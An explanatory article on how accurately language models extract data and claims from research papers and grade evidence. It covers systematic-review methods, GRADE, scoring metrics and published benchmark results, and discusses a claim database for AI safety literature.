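# How reliable machine-assisted claim extraction and evidence grading would be for AI safety research

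## What do claim extraction and evidence grading involve?

Evidence synthesis means gathering the studies on a question and deciding what they show together. It includes claim extraction, which is taking one assertion from a document and recording it in a fixed format, and evidence grading, which is rating how much confidence the studies behind an assertion deserve. People have long done both by hand, especially in medicine. In the last few years, researchers have also used large language models for this work. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can read a paper and fill in a form about it. A group that trusted the results could build a claim database, a searchable collection of the recorded claims, often with links showing which claims support or contradict others.

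Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine, and so does the standard procedure, the systematic review.

### The steps of a systematic review

A systematic review is an attempt to collect all the empirical evidence that meets criteria set in advance, to answer one specific question. The best-known producer is Cochrane, a non-profit network founded in 1993 that publishes a handbook of methods. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) explains that the main problem with looking up studies ad hoc is bias, and that most of the rules for systematic reviews exist to prevent it.

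The team starts with a question, which for a treatment usually names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). For example, "Does exercise help depression?" is too vague, so the team might ask "Among adults with moderate depression, does a supervised exercise programme lower symptom scores after twelve weeks, compared with no programme?" The team then publishes a protocol with the question and the planned methods. It does this early because even honest reviewers may choose the outcomes and comparisons that suit them if they already know the findings.

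The team should then search for studies as widely as it can. A search limited to published articles, or to articles in English, can miss studies because of what they found. Reviewers then screen the studies, first by abstract and then by full text, and discard any that fail the criteria.

Data extraction means copying specified facts and figures from each remaining study into a table. Some of this is plain transcription, but some requires the extractor to convert or calculate, as *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) points out. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) stresses that the unit is the study, not the report, since a single trial may appear in a registry entry, a conference abstract and several articles, sometimes with no author in common and with numbers that disagree. An extractor who misses the connection counts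 the same patients twice. Cochrane wants at least two people to extract the data independently, and it does not publish reviews by a single person.

The reviewers also assess each study's risk of bias, the chance that a flaw in its design or conduct pushed the result in one direction. For randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment, Li and colleagues list five places to look:

- the randomisation itself;
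- departures from the treatment as planned;
- missing outcome data;
- the way the investigators measured the outcome;
- the choice of which result to report.

If the studies are similar enough, the team pools them in a meta-analysis. Most methods of pooling are versions of a weighted average:

pooled effect = sum of (effect × weight) / sum of weights

A common choice for a study's weight in the pooled result is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so that large, precise studies count for more. Because the arithmetic is easy, people are tempted to start with it. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) open their chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* with the heading "Do not start here!" and warn that a pooled number can seriously mislead when the earlier steps were careless. The last step is to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome.

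A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to the handbook's opening chapter, *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024). Reviewers want to use machines largely because of this delay.

### Which steps language models perform

Automation in this field predates chatbots. Cochrane has used machine learning to find randomised trials since 2016. Language models now play some part in nearly every step. *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, which compares quality ratings by two models with ratings by people, lists formulating questions, searching, screening and extracting data among language models' uses. Models can also do the calculations for a meta-analysis.

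Reviewers trust language models with some steps more than others. The 2026 tutorial *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* describes their performance in developing searches as reasonable and recommends that people confirm screening results. It is more cautious about data extraction, where models have omitted outcomes and made up numbers. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of attempts to keep medical guidelines continuously up to date, gives a less favorable assessment of the early steps. It finds that models can write the syntax of a database search but cannot yet reliably carry out the search or the screening by themselves.

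Cochrane judged screening and data extraction the most promising stages for such tools, and chose tools for its own trial accordingly. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because extraction is tedious and labour-intensive, and a tool that still needs checking may save a great deal of work. Such assessments also go out of date quickly. Gartlehner notes that a newer model may have replaced the one studied by the time the study is complete.

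Cochrane currently allows review authors to use AI if they disclose it, keep a person overseeing it and take responsibility for the final text. The RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) guidance, published in March 2026, is more detailed. According to Cochrane's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, the guidance gives a separate recommendation for each type of tool at each stage.

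### A claim record, field by field

Suppose investigators randomly assign 200 adults over 65 to take either a daily tablet or a placebo through one winter. Of the 100 people on the tablet, 12 develop a chest infection, compared with 20 of the 100 on placebo. A claim record for this result might look like this.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Statement | Adults over 65 who took the tablet had fewer chest infections than those who took a placebo |
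| Population | 200 adults over 65, living at home |
| Intervention | One tablet daily |
| Comparison | Placebo |
| Outcome and time | Chest infection, confirmed by X-ray, within six months |
| Study design | Randomised trial, two groups |
| Counts | Tablet: 12 of 100. Placebo: 20 of 100 |
| Value (calculated) | Risk ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.16 |
| Date of source | March 2025 |
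| Source passage | Results, second paragraph: "Infection occurred in 12 of 100 participants on the tablet and 20 of 100 on placebo" |
| Extractor and date | Initials or model version; 4 May 2026 |

The fields from population to time hold the claim's conditions, without which it would seem to apply to everyone. The record also links to its provenance, the source passage, so a second reader can check the entry against the exact words without rereading the paper.

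The risk was 12/100 = 0.12 in the treated group and 20/100 = 0.20 in the control group. The risk ratio is the first divided by the second, 0.12/0.20 = 0.60, so people on the tablet had 60% of the risk of people on placebo, a relative reduction of 40%. The risk difference is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, or eight fewer infections per hundred people. A record needs the counts as well as the ratio because the same ratio can describe very different benefits, as Cochrane points out in its handbook. For example, a risk ratio of 0.75 fits a fall in risk from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%.

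A small error in the definition changes the result. The odds ratio divides the number of people with an infection by the number without one in each group, then compares the groups, which gives (12/88)/(20/80), or about 0.55. An extractor who reports that figure as a risk ratio exaggerates the effect, a mistake Cochrane describes as quite common in published work. Counting the people who stayed well instead gives 88/80 = 1.10 from the same trial.

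The confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For a risk ratio, it is calculated on the log scale, where the standard error here is √(1/12 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100), or about 0.34. The resulting interval is 0.31 to 1.16, which ranges from a 69% reduction in infections to a 16% increase.

A second invented trial shows how the record is used when trials are pooled. This trial has 1,000 people in each group, with 90 infections on the tablet and 100 on placebo, so its risk ratio is 0.90. The small trial gets a weight of about 9 and the large one about 52, and the pooled risk ratio is 0.85, much closer to the large trial's 0.90.

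### Three tasks that people often confuse

Extraction means recording what the source reports. For the invented trial, an extractor succeeds if it records 12 of 100 and 20 of 100 with the right groups, outcome and period. It can fail by omitting a detail, such as the age limit, or by making one up, such as a dose that the paper never gives.

Support grading takes a claim and a source, and labels whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does not bear on it. The passage in the table supports the statement in the first row but does not bear on the claim that the tablet protects children. Some pairs are harder to label, such as this passage and the claim "the tablet makes no difference". The counts suggest a difference, but the confidence interval includes a risk ratio of 1, which means no difference, so a grader who answers "contradicts" would overstate what the trial can show.

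Evidence grading is judging how much confidence a study, or the whole body of studies, deserves. A claim can pass the first two tasks and still rest on weak evidence. The record above is an exact copy, and its source passage backs its statement, but the trial saw only 32 infections in all. If chance had put four more of them in the tablet group and four fewer in the placebo group, there would have been no difference between the groups. The word "supported" causes much of the confusion because in ordinary speech it suggests both that a source agrees with a claim and that the claim has good evidence behind it. A database that stored one label for both would give this trial's finding the same label as a finding from fifty large trials.

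### How GRADE rates certainty

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used medical scheme for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. It grew out of an informal collaboration that began in 2000, when health organisations were using many different grading systems. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. The scheme has four levels, which Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides, defines roughly like this:

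| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | Great confidence that the true effect lies close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

A rating applies to one outcome across a set of studies, not to a whole paper. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of compression stockings on long flights. It rates the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots as high, but the evidence that they reduce swelling, from an overlapping set of trials, as low. The swelling evidence is rated low because the investigators used an unvalidated measure and knew who was wearing the stockings.

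Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high. Evidence from other designs usually starts at low, since the people who received a treatment may have already differed from those who didn't. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the rating, usually by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

- **Risk of bias.** The studies themselves have flaws. Schünemann and colleagues would take off two levels for the evidence on surgery for slipped discs, where the long-term result rested on one trial in which the surgeon, knowing who had had the operation, rated the outcome.
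- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree and nobody can say why. Disagreement with a good explanation is different: surgery on the neck arteries helps patients with severe narrowing and appears to harm those with little, so reviewers report the two groups separately.
- **Indirectness.** The studies answer a neighbouring question. They may cover only people with diabetes when the review is about heart patients in general, or measure a stand-in for the outcome that matters.
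- **Imprecision.** There are too few people or events. Cochrane's slides suggest a minimum of about 400 events as a rule of thumb, and reviewers also look at whether the confidence interval takes in both a worthwhile benefit and no effect.
- **Publication bias.** Studies with unwelcome results may have stayed in a drawer. Fourteen trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large benefits, but together they enrolled only 1,432 patients and most had heavy sponsor involvement.

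Reviewers can also raise a rating, mostly for non-randomised studies, when the effect is large, when it grows with the dose, or when every plausible bias would have worked against the finding. For example, observational studies of bicycle helmets get a moderate rating this way.

If the invented tablet trial were the only evidence, its certainty rating would start at high and drop at least one level for imprecision. A strict reviewer might lower it by two. Under GRADE, reviewers state a reason for each downgrade, but two competent reviewers can still end up a level apart.

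### How to score an extractor or a grader

Testing a person or a program requires a reference standard, which is the set of answers taken as correct. In this field people nearly always produce it, and they make mistakes. In one of Gartlehner's tests, the model's output revealed errors in the human extraction, including a confusion of 1.1 with 11.1. Elsewhere, two teams differed and neither was wrong, because the instructions had not specified which results to copy. One team copied results for everyone assigned to a treatment, and the other only for those who had followed the treatment plan.

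Suppose a form has 25 fields and a paper contains the answers to 20 of them. A model fills in 16 fields, 15 correctly and one incorrectly. Of the nine it leaves blank, five are correct because the paper doesn't contain the answers, and four should have been filled in.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all fields handled correctly: (15 + 5)/25 = 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of extracted items that are right: 15/16, about 94%.
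- **Recall** is the share of the items present that the model extracted correctly: 15/20 = 75%.

A reader who saw only this model's high precision would not know that it had skipped four results. High precision with low recall indicates omission. Fabrication lowers precision because each invented entry increases the number of extracted items but not the number of correct ones.

Grades call for another measure, because two raters who mostly use the same label will often agree by luck. Kappa subtracts that luck:

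kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 claims, each marks 90 as supported and 10 as not, and they agree on 86. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 86% agreement rate therefore reflects little shared judgement. Even a high kappa would not prove that the raters are right, since both may make the same mistake.

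### Why people want this for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its literature is growing fast and is spread across conference papers, preprints, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, and posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. To find out whether a method of catching deceptive behaviour works, a reader has to search all of these places, notice which results describe the same experiment, and work out whether conflicting results came from tests of the same model under the same conditions.

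A claim database would, in principle, do much of that collecting once for everybody. A user could ask for every result on the method, sort them by model and date, see where they conflict and click through to the original passages. Speed matters even more in AI safety than in medicine. A review that took two years would describe AI systems that their makers had already replaced, whereas a model could extract a new paper's claims and add them to the database the day the paper came out.

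## How accurately do language models extract data from medical studies?

Before relying on a database that a model fills in, people need to know how often its entries are right. Most measurements of this accuracy come from medicine, and the published scores range from 28% to 96%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tests rather than in the models. Researchers asked for different information, marked the answers more or less strictly, and used reference standards of uneven quality.

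### Why the headline scores differ

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora, Cento and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests and one of the best results. The test covered otto-SR, a system in which several language models carry out the steps of a review in turn, and used 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven published reviews. otto-SR extracted 93.1% of the data points correctly, leaving about 310 wrong, compared with 79.7% correct for graduate-level researchers. The extraction model was OpenAI's o3-mini-high, according to the otto-SR web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

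The full-sized o3 did much worse on different papers. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) used a published review of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia to build a data extraction system. They refined the system's instructions on the review's 290 trials, then ran it without human help on five newer ones. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, extracted 61.6% of the fields correctly, and o3 extracted 75.3%.

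Yet the same system, again with GPT-4o, scored 96.3% on ten psoriasis trials. For these trials, Kataoka and colleagues asked for four variables at a time and had the model look again for anything it had left blank. On the insomnia trials, this method was the least accurate of four, at 54.9%, because the model filled in nearly everything, including about 97% of the fields that should have stayed blank. The psoriasis form had few such fields, so filling them in did little harm to the score. Some of the correct answers for the insomnia trials also came from the trials' authors on request and could not be found in the papers.

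Reported accuracy also depends on how answers are marked. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) describe testing GPT-4o and Elicit, an AI research assistant, in July 2024 on 30 articles from three reviews. Each tool answered three questions about each article, for a total of 90 answers per tool. Precision and recall were both 92% for Elicit, and 91% and 89% for GPT-4o, but these scores count an answer with one missing data point as correct. If only complete answers count, Elicit got 80 of 90 right (89%) and GPT-4o got 76 (84%). Both tools did well on study design and population. On the outcome data that each review needed, Elicit scored only 77% and GPT-4o 80%, even under the more lenient marking.

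### Outcome numbers are harder than background facts

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, April 2026) tested language models on 36 trials behind five questions in a Japanese guideline on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models dated from spring 2024, about two years before the paper came out. Each model filled in 504 cells of background, such as the study design and who could take part, and 208 cells of outcomes, such as deaths in each group. Each did the full extraction three times, weeks apart.

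| Model | Background cells free of error | Outcome cells free of error | Background answers that agreed across sessions | Outcome answers that agreed across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 76.3% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% | 89.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% | 91.3% | 56.9% |

Part of the gap between background and outcomes comes from stricter scoring of outcomes. A background cell counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right, while an outcome cell could have no problems with its numbers.

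The gap between statistical results and other study details remains when researchers score both the same way. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025; journal version 2026) tested three models from 2024 or early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini, on 58 trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. With general instructions, the models found 52% to 75% of the basic study information and 70% to 76% of the details that bear on risk of bias, such as blinding. They found only 21% to 45% of the statistical results, although 86% to 94% of those they extracted were correct.

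A likely reason is that papers usually state a trial's design in a conventional phrase near the start, while the results may be spread over several tables and a supplement. There may be separate figures for each time point, subgroup and method of analysis, and the extractor has to pick the one the review needs.

This may also be why naming the outcomes in advance helps. When Li, Mathrani and Susnjak wrote separate instructions for each medical topic and listed the outcomes to look for, recall rose by about 15 percentage points on average. Gemini's recall on statistical results rose from 45% to 76%. Asking the models to review their own answers added less than two points on average. Oami and colleagues also found that self-review helped little, except that it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on outcomes from 28% to 63%.

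### Omitted, misplaced and invented values

In these tests, language models made data up fairly rarely, and most of their errors were omissions. Oami and colleagues classified 73% to 93% of outcome errors as omissions, depending on the model, and 4% to 10% as fabrications. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak counted about 22,200 errors of all kinds, of which 88% were missing fields and 10% were wrong values. In one example of a wrong value, a model gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17.

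Some of those omissions may have occurred because part of the papers' text never reached the models. The longest paper in the set was 3,871 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 2,900 words, which is short for a full trial report with its tables.

In some tests, models gave wrong values more often than they left out answers. Of the fields that had an answer in the five insomnia trials, o3 got 74.9% right and about 19% wrong, and left 6.5% blank. Wrong values made up an even larger share of the errors in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models. The researchers asked four models for 22 facts about each of 91 papers on machine learning for brain scans, and 90% to 97% of the errors were wrong values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote "not reported" in place of a real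 answer only 26 times in 2,002 entries. These results are probably due in part to the many fields that offered a fixed list of options, which encourages guessing, and to the researchers counting a correct value in the wrong format as an error.

A wrong value is usually a real number from the wrong place, such as another group, time point or analysis. Helms Andersen and colleagues found only four cases of "confabulation" in Elicit's 90 answers and three in GPT-4o's, even though their definition included mislabelled and rounded figures. Three of Elicit's answers and two of GPT-4o's contained figures that appeared nowhere in the article.

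Misplaced numbers may be worse for a claim database than invented ones because they are harder to catch. A checker who searches the paper for an invented number won't find it, but a misplaced number does appear in the paper, and the checker has to read the table headings to see that it belongs to a different group. Omissions are even harder to notice if the database has no empty field to mark the gap. A user who finds no record of a side effect can't tell whether the trial didn't report one or the model missed it.

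### The same model can give different answers

When Oami and colleagues repeated their extractions with the same instructions, only 45% to 66% of outcome answers agreed across sessions. Agreement was also a poor indicator of accuracy, since Gemini 1.5 Pro's outcome answers were more consistent than GPT-4o's but correct less than half as often.

The researchers used the companies' chat websites, so they could not fix the model version or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Answers can still vary when the temperature is low. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, ran Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the UK Health Security Agency's own computers with the temperature close to zero. They extracted each field from 16 studies ten times in a row. On average, the most common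 answer came up about seven times in ten. They counted changes of wording as differences, so the underlying facts must have agreed somewhat more often.

Two groups that used the same model to build a database from the same papers could get different records. Most evaluations run each model only once, so a gap of one or two points between models may be due to chance.

### Results for the models of 2026

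Oami and colleagues took about two weeks in 2024 to extract their data, but human review of the answers lasted until January 2026. Models improved during that time. When Kataoka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o3, which was released eleven months later, and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by nearly 14 points, although they tested only five trials.

Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026), in *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, tested some of the newest models with published results. They asked for 18 facts about each of 43 psychology papers and marked the answers by meaning. Claude 4.6 Opus got 91.3% right, the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku 90.6% and GPT-5.2 88.7%. GPT-5 mini got 79.6%, mostly because it declined to answer more often. The researchers had told the models to write "check" when they were unsure, and GPT-5 mini did so 11% of the time, against 1% to 3% for the others.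 Its rate of false answers, 9.3%, was close to GPT-5.2's 8.8%. Running Claude 4.6 Opus on all 43 papers cost $10.70, or about 25 cents a paper.

Accuracy again depended on the item being extracted. Averaged across the models, it was 100% for the title and 98% for the sample size, but only 73% for both the country where the data were collected and the list of software packages used to estimate the networks. A list that omitted a package or included an extra one counted as wrong.

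These psychology papers and the brain-scan papers don't test extraction from clinical trials. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on surgical studies, but only eight of them. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan posted in June, describes a larger test that will compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human team on 100 randomised trials. AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores from early 2026 probably understate what the best models can do now.

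### How accurate are people?

A model that gets 10% of its entries wrong may be no less reliable than the people it would replace. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviewed the research on human extractors and found only six studies, with high error rates in nearly all of them.

That review reports a check of 27 meta-analyses in which researchers extracted the data again from two trials in each. In 17 of the 27 (63%), the original data for at least one of the two trials had an error large enough to shift that trial's result by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The 63% is easy to misread as the share of trials with such an error, which was between 31% and 63% (17 to 34 of the 54 trials).

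Another study in the review counted errors item by item, which is closer to how researchers score models. The typical extractor got about a quarter of the items wrong. Error rates were between 24% and 28% for both beginners and experienced extractors, although the experienced ones were generally faster. Given these error rates, the 79.7% that Cao and colleagues report for graduate-level researchers is not surprisingly low.

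Experience did seem to matter in a different test. When two people independently worked out a trial's effect from the same paper, experienced methodologists reached nearly the same figure for 61% of trials and PhD students for 46%. Training may help here because working out an effect requires more choices, such as which scale and time point to use, than copying an item does.

The human baseline also depends on the extraction procedure. Mathes and colleagues describe a comparison in which two people who extracted data independently made fewer errors than one person whose work a colleague checked. The difference was about 22%, and the independent method took 49 minutes longer on average. Trained people often disagree before they discuss their answers. In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction* (Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2025), two researchers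 read ten papers that modelled the spread of COVID-19 and recorded 60 facts. They differed on 17 and settled the differences by discussion, with a third researcher for the hardest ones.

"Human accuracy" can mean the accuracy of one person working alone, who might score 75%, or of a pair who resolve their differences, who would do better. If the pair's agreed answers are the reference standard, as in the test of Elicit, the pair scores 100% by definition and the model can at best match that score. A claim that a model beats humans therefore means little unless it specifies which humans and what procedure they followed.

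### When the reference standard is wrong

A model loses marks for correct answers wherever the reference standard is wrong. If 5% of the standard's answers are wrong, a perfect extractor scores 95%, and readers can't tell from the score that the missing 5% came from errors in the standard.

Mahmoudi and colleagues rechecked the papers wherever GPT-4 repeatedly disagreed with the answers two researchers had agreed on. In four cases, GPT-4 was right and the researchers were wrong. All four were among the 30 simplest facts, such as the place a study covered, so the researchers' answers were wrong on at least 13% of those.

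Simsa and colleagues took their reference answers from an existing dataset that other researchers had coded by hand. They rechecked the 65 entries on which most of the models had been marked wrong and corrected 20, about 2.6% of all entries. That is enough to change the ranking of models whose scores differ by a point or two.

Rechecking of this kind is fairer to the models, but it tends to bias their scores upward because the researchers rechecked only the entries marked wrong. If a model and the human coder had made the same mistake, the entry counted as correct and the researchers did not check it again.

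Blinded adjudication is more even-handed because it doesn't assume the human answer is correct. A judge reads the paper and decides which of the two answers is right, without knowing which came from the machine. Cao and colleagues set their reference standard after a blinded adjudication of the original reviews' data. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, used blinded judges when they measured 91.0% accuracy for machine extraction that a person had then checked. A model's phrasing can reveal which answer is the machine's, so the plan for the 100-trial test has a team member first remove remarks such as an explanation that the mean age was unavailable.

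The judge in that plan will read the paper only where the two teams disagree, and so will miss any error that both teams make in the same way. Suppose the teams extract 100 items and agree on 77. The judge rules on the other 23 and finds the machine right on 14, the humans right on 6 and both wrong on 3. If all 77 agreed items count as correct, the machine scores 91% and the humans 83%. But if both teams misread the same confusing table and four of the agreed answers are wrong, the true scores are 87% and 79%. The machine's eight-point lead is real, but both totals are four points too high. Blinded adjudication is therefore better for finding which of two methods is more accurate than for estimating how many errors a finished database would contain.

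Some disagreements have no right answer, so a judge can't settle them. When two people graded the sepsis extractions, they agreed only 76% to 87% of the time on whether an answer about outcomes contained an error.

### Papers without a standard format

Trial reports are among the most orderly research papers. They describe groups, counts, a main outcome and a follow-up period, generally in the same terms. Most other literature is less consistent, and a few of these evaluations give an idea of how much accuracy drops on it.

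Simmons and colleagues had Llama 3 extract data from a mix of trials, surveys, interview studies and simulations. Reviewers judged 68% of its entries acceptable by the standard they would apply to a colleague. The figure was 92% for the study's objective and setting, and 50% for its outcomes. The results don't suggest that trials were easier than the other studies, but the sample included only two trials. On the COVID-19 modelling papers, GPT-4 got 28 of 30 plainly stated facts right. It got only 15 of 30 right when it had to judge how a model represented human behaviour, such as whether the simulation included people's compliance with the rules or the paper only mentioned it. These scores came after seven rounds of rewriting the instructions on the same ten papers, so scores on new papers might well be lower.

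The brain-scan papers are the closest of these to AI research, because each describes how a machine-learning system was trained and tested. In February 2026, Sulaimanov and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on extracting data from them. Gemini had the best overall score, 56.4%. Scores for individual fields varied far more than the overall scores.

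| Field | Exact matches, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| Year of publication | 99% to 100% |
| Type of AI (deep learning, other machine learning or both) | 87% to 91% |
| Risk that test data leaked into training | 26% to 81% |
| Sample size | 4% to 57% |
| Whether the paper explains clearly how it split its data | 3% to 32% |
| How the paper defined the correct answers | 2% to 10% |
| Model architecture | 1% to 6% |
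| Main performance result | 0% |

The last row shows how misleading exact matching can be. The models scored 89% to 98% on the main result when the researchers accepted any answer with the same meaning. Exact matching had rejected answers that, for example, wrote a percentage as a decimal or gave results for several groups of patients where the reference had one. The name of the journal, which papers usually print on the first page, matched only about 30% of the time, probably also because of formatting. Some of the other low scores may have the same cause, such as the one for model architecture, which a paper can describe in many ways. Formatting is less likely to explain a low score on a yes-or-no field like the one on splitting the data, where the models and the experts must have disagreed about what counts as clear. Extended reasoning might have helped the models with these fields, but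 the researchers had switched it off.

Both 2026 tests found that accuracy depended much more on the field being extracted than on the paper. This is somewhat encouraging for recording a less orderly literature, because whoever designs the form chooses the fields. A fact that a paper states once, in predictable words, is fairly safe to extract from almost any kind of document. In an AI safety paper, such facts would include the title, the date and probably the names of the models tested. Experimental conditions and the criteria for success are more like the fields in the lower half of the table.

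The models of 2024 and early 2025 found most of a trial's statistical results only when the instructions named the outcomes to look for. Someone who reviews blood pressure trials can list those outcomes before reading any papers, but someone building a database of whatever papers claim has to rely on general instructions. With instructions like these, the models missed more than half of the results. In AI safety research, the source may also be a forum post that describes an experiment in four paragraphs and a chart, and none of these researchers tested a model on anything like that.

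## Do extracted claims keep a paper's meaning, and can a model check that they do?

A medical extraction form lists what the model should look for, such as the number of deaths in each group. Much of what a paper contributes doesn't fit such a form. For example, a paper may report that a method worked on large models but failed when the instructions changed, or that two earlier results conflict. To record claims like these, an extractor has to decide which sentences make a claim worth storing, then reword each one so that a reader can understand it without the paper. Either step can change the meaning, so a careful system also has a model compare the finished claim with its source.

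### From one sentence to separate claims

An extractor for prose splits the text into single assertions, rewrites each one to make sense alone, and attaches the passage it came from. *eTracer* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing a model's answers to their sources, defines a claim as a fact that is atomic (it makes only one assertion), independent (it needs no surrounding text) and verifiable.

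A sentence from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, shows what can go wrong. It is one of the examples in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The investigators concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg beat placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin. They reported no effect on body mass index (BMI).

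| Step | Claim about blood sugar | Claim about BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control | There was no effect on BMI |
| Rewrite | In young people with type 2 diabetes, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week improved blood sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks | In young people with type 2 diabetes, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week had no effect on BMI over 26 weeks, compared with placebo |
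| Attach the passage | The investigators' whole sentence | The whole sentence, not just the last few words |

Splitting removes the comparison group and the conditions. Without the word "placebo", a reader could take the first claim to mean that patients improved compared with their earlier results, or that dulaglutide worked better than metformin. An extractor can also split too far, for example by writing one claim for patients on metformin and another for patients not on it. Both would go beyond the original sentence, because a trial can include both kinds of patient without showing that the drug worked in each.

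Rewriting a claim restores missing details, but the extractor has to guess which ones belong. The investigators mention neither placebo nor 26 weeks when they discuss BMI, and the extractor assumed both in the rewritten claim. "No effect" probably means the trial did not detect a difference, which is a weaker finding. A careful extractor would check the BMI figures in the results before storing the claim.

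The record also has to show whether a claim is a paper's own finding or one repeated from another paper. The conclusion here is the investigators' own, but if a later paper repeats it in the introduction, an extractor may record it as a new finding, and the database will then count one result twice.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarised this trial by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for the condition in young people. The summary leaves out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it adds a claim of safety, which the investigators' conclusion does not mention.

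Hedges can disappear in the same way. In another of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, investigators reported that a procedure on the deep veins of the leg was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully on patients who had no conventional options left. DeepSeek's summary called the procedure "safe and effective", but surgeons can perform a procedure successfully without it helping patients more than an alternative would have.

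### Finding claims and evidence in AI papers

An extractor has to find a claim and the evidence for it, which may be many pages away, before it can reword the claim. Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Validate Science*, using 100 AI and machine learning papers from 2024. Four PhD students marked the claims in each paper and linked them to the supporting passages. Six models then tried to do the same, with instructions to list every claim, major or minor, along with its location, an exact quotation and the evidence for or against it.

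The researchers call the test CLAIM-BENCH. They tried three ways of prompting, and these are each model's best results:

| Model | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 57% | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 60% | 33% | 66% |
| Llama 70B | 60% | 56% | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini (November 2024 test version) | 48% | 64% | 30% | 52% |
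| Phi-3.5-MoE | 40% | 72% | 25% | 63% |
| Ministral 8B | 39% | 61% | 31% | 52% |

The models were better at recognising claims than at finding the evidence for them. More than half of the passages each model offered as evidence were ones the students had not marked. Precision was therefore below 50%, much lower than the around 90% that models reached on trial data.

The reference standard is partly responsible. It contains a little over 300 pairs of claim and evidence, or about three per paper, and most machine-learning papers make more assertions than that. Some of the models' "wrong" claims may have been real ones that the students passed over. When other annotators marked 30 of the papers again, they often disagreed with the first group. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

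F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

People scored against each other reached an F1 of 0.76 on claims and 0.66 on evidence, while the best models, scored against the students' answers, reached 0.59 and 0.47. The models did worse than people, but by less than the table suggests. The annotators' kappa on evidence was only 0.30, probably because they often chose different sentences to support the same claim.

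Having a model search the paper again for each claim produced more claim-evidence pairs, but also more false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned 639 pairs this way, compared with 174 when it listed all the claims first and then looked for all the evidence. All six models are from 2024, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed. Newer models would not resolve the disagreement between people, which is about what counts as a claim.

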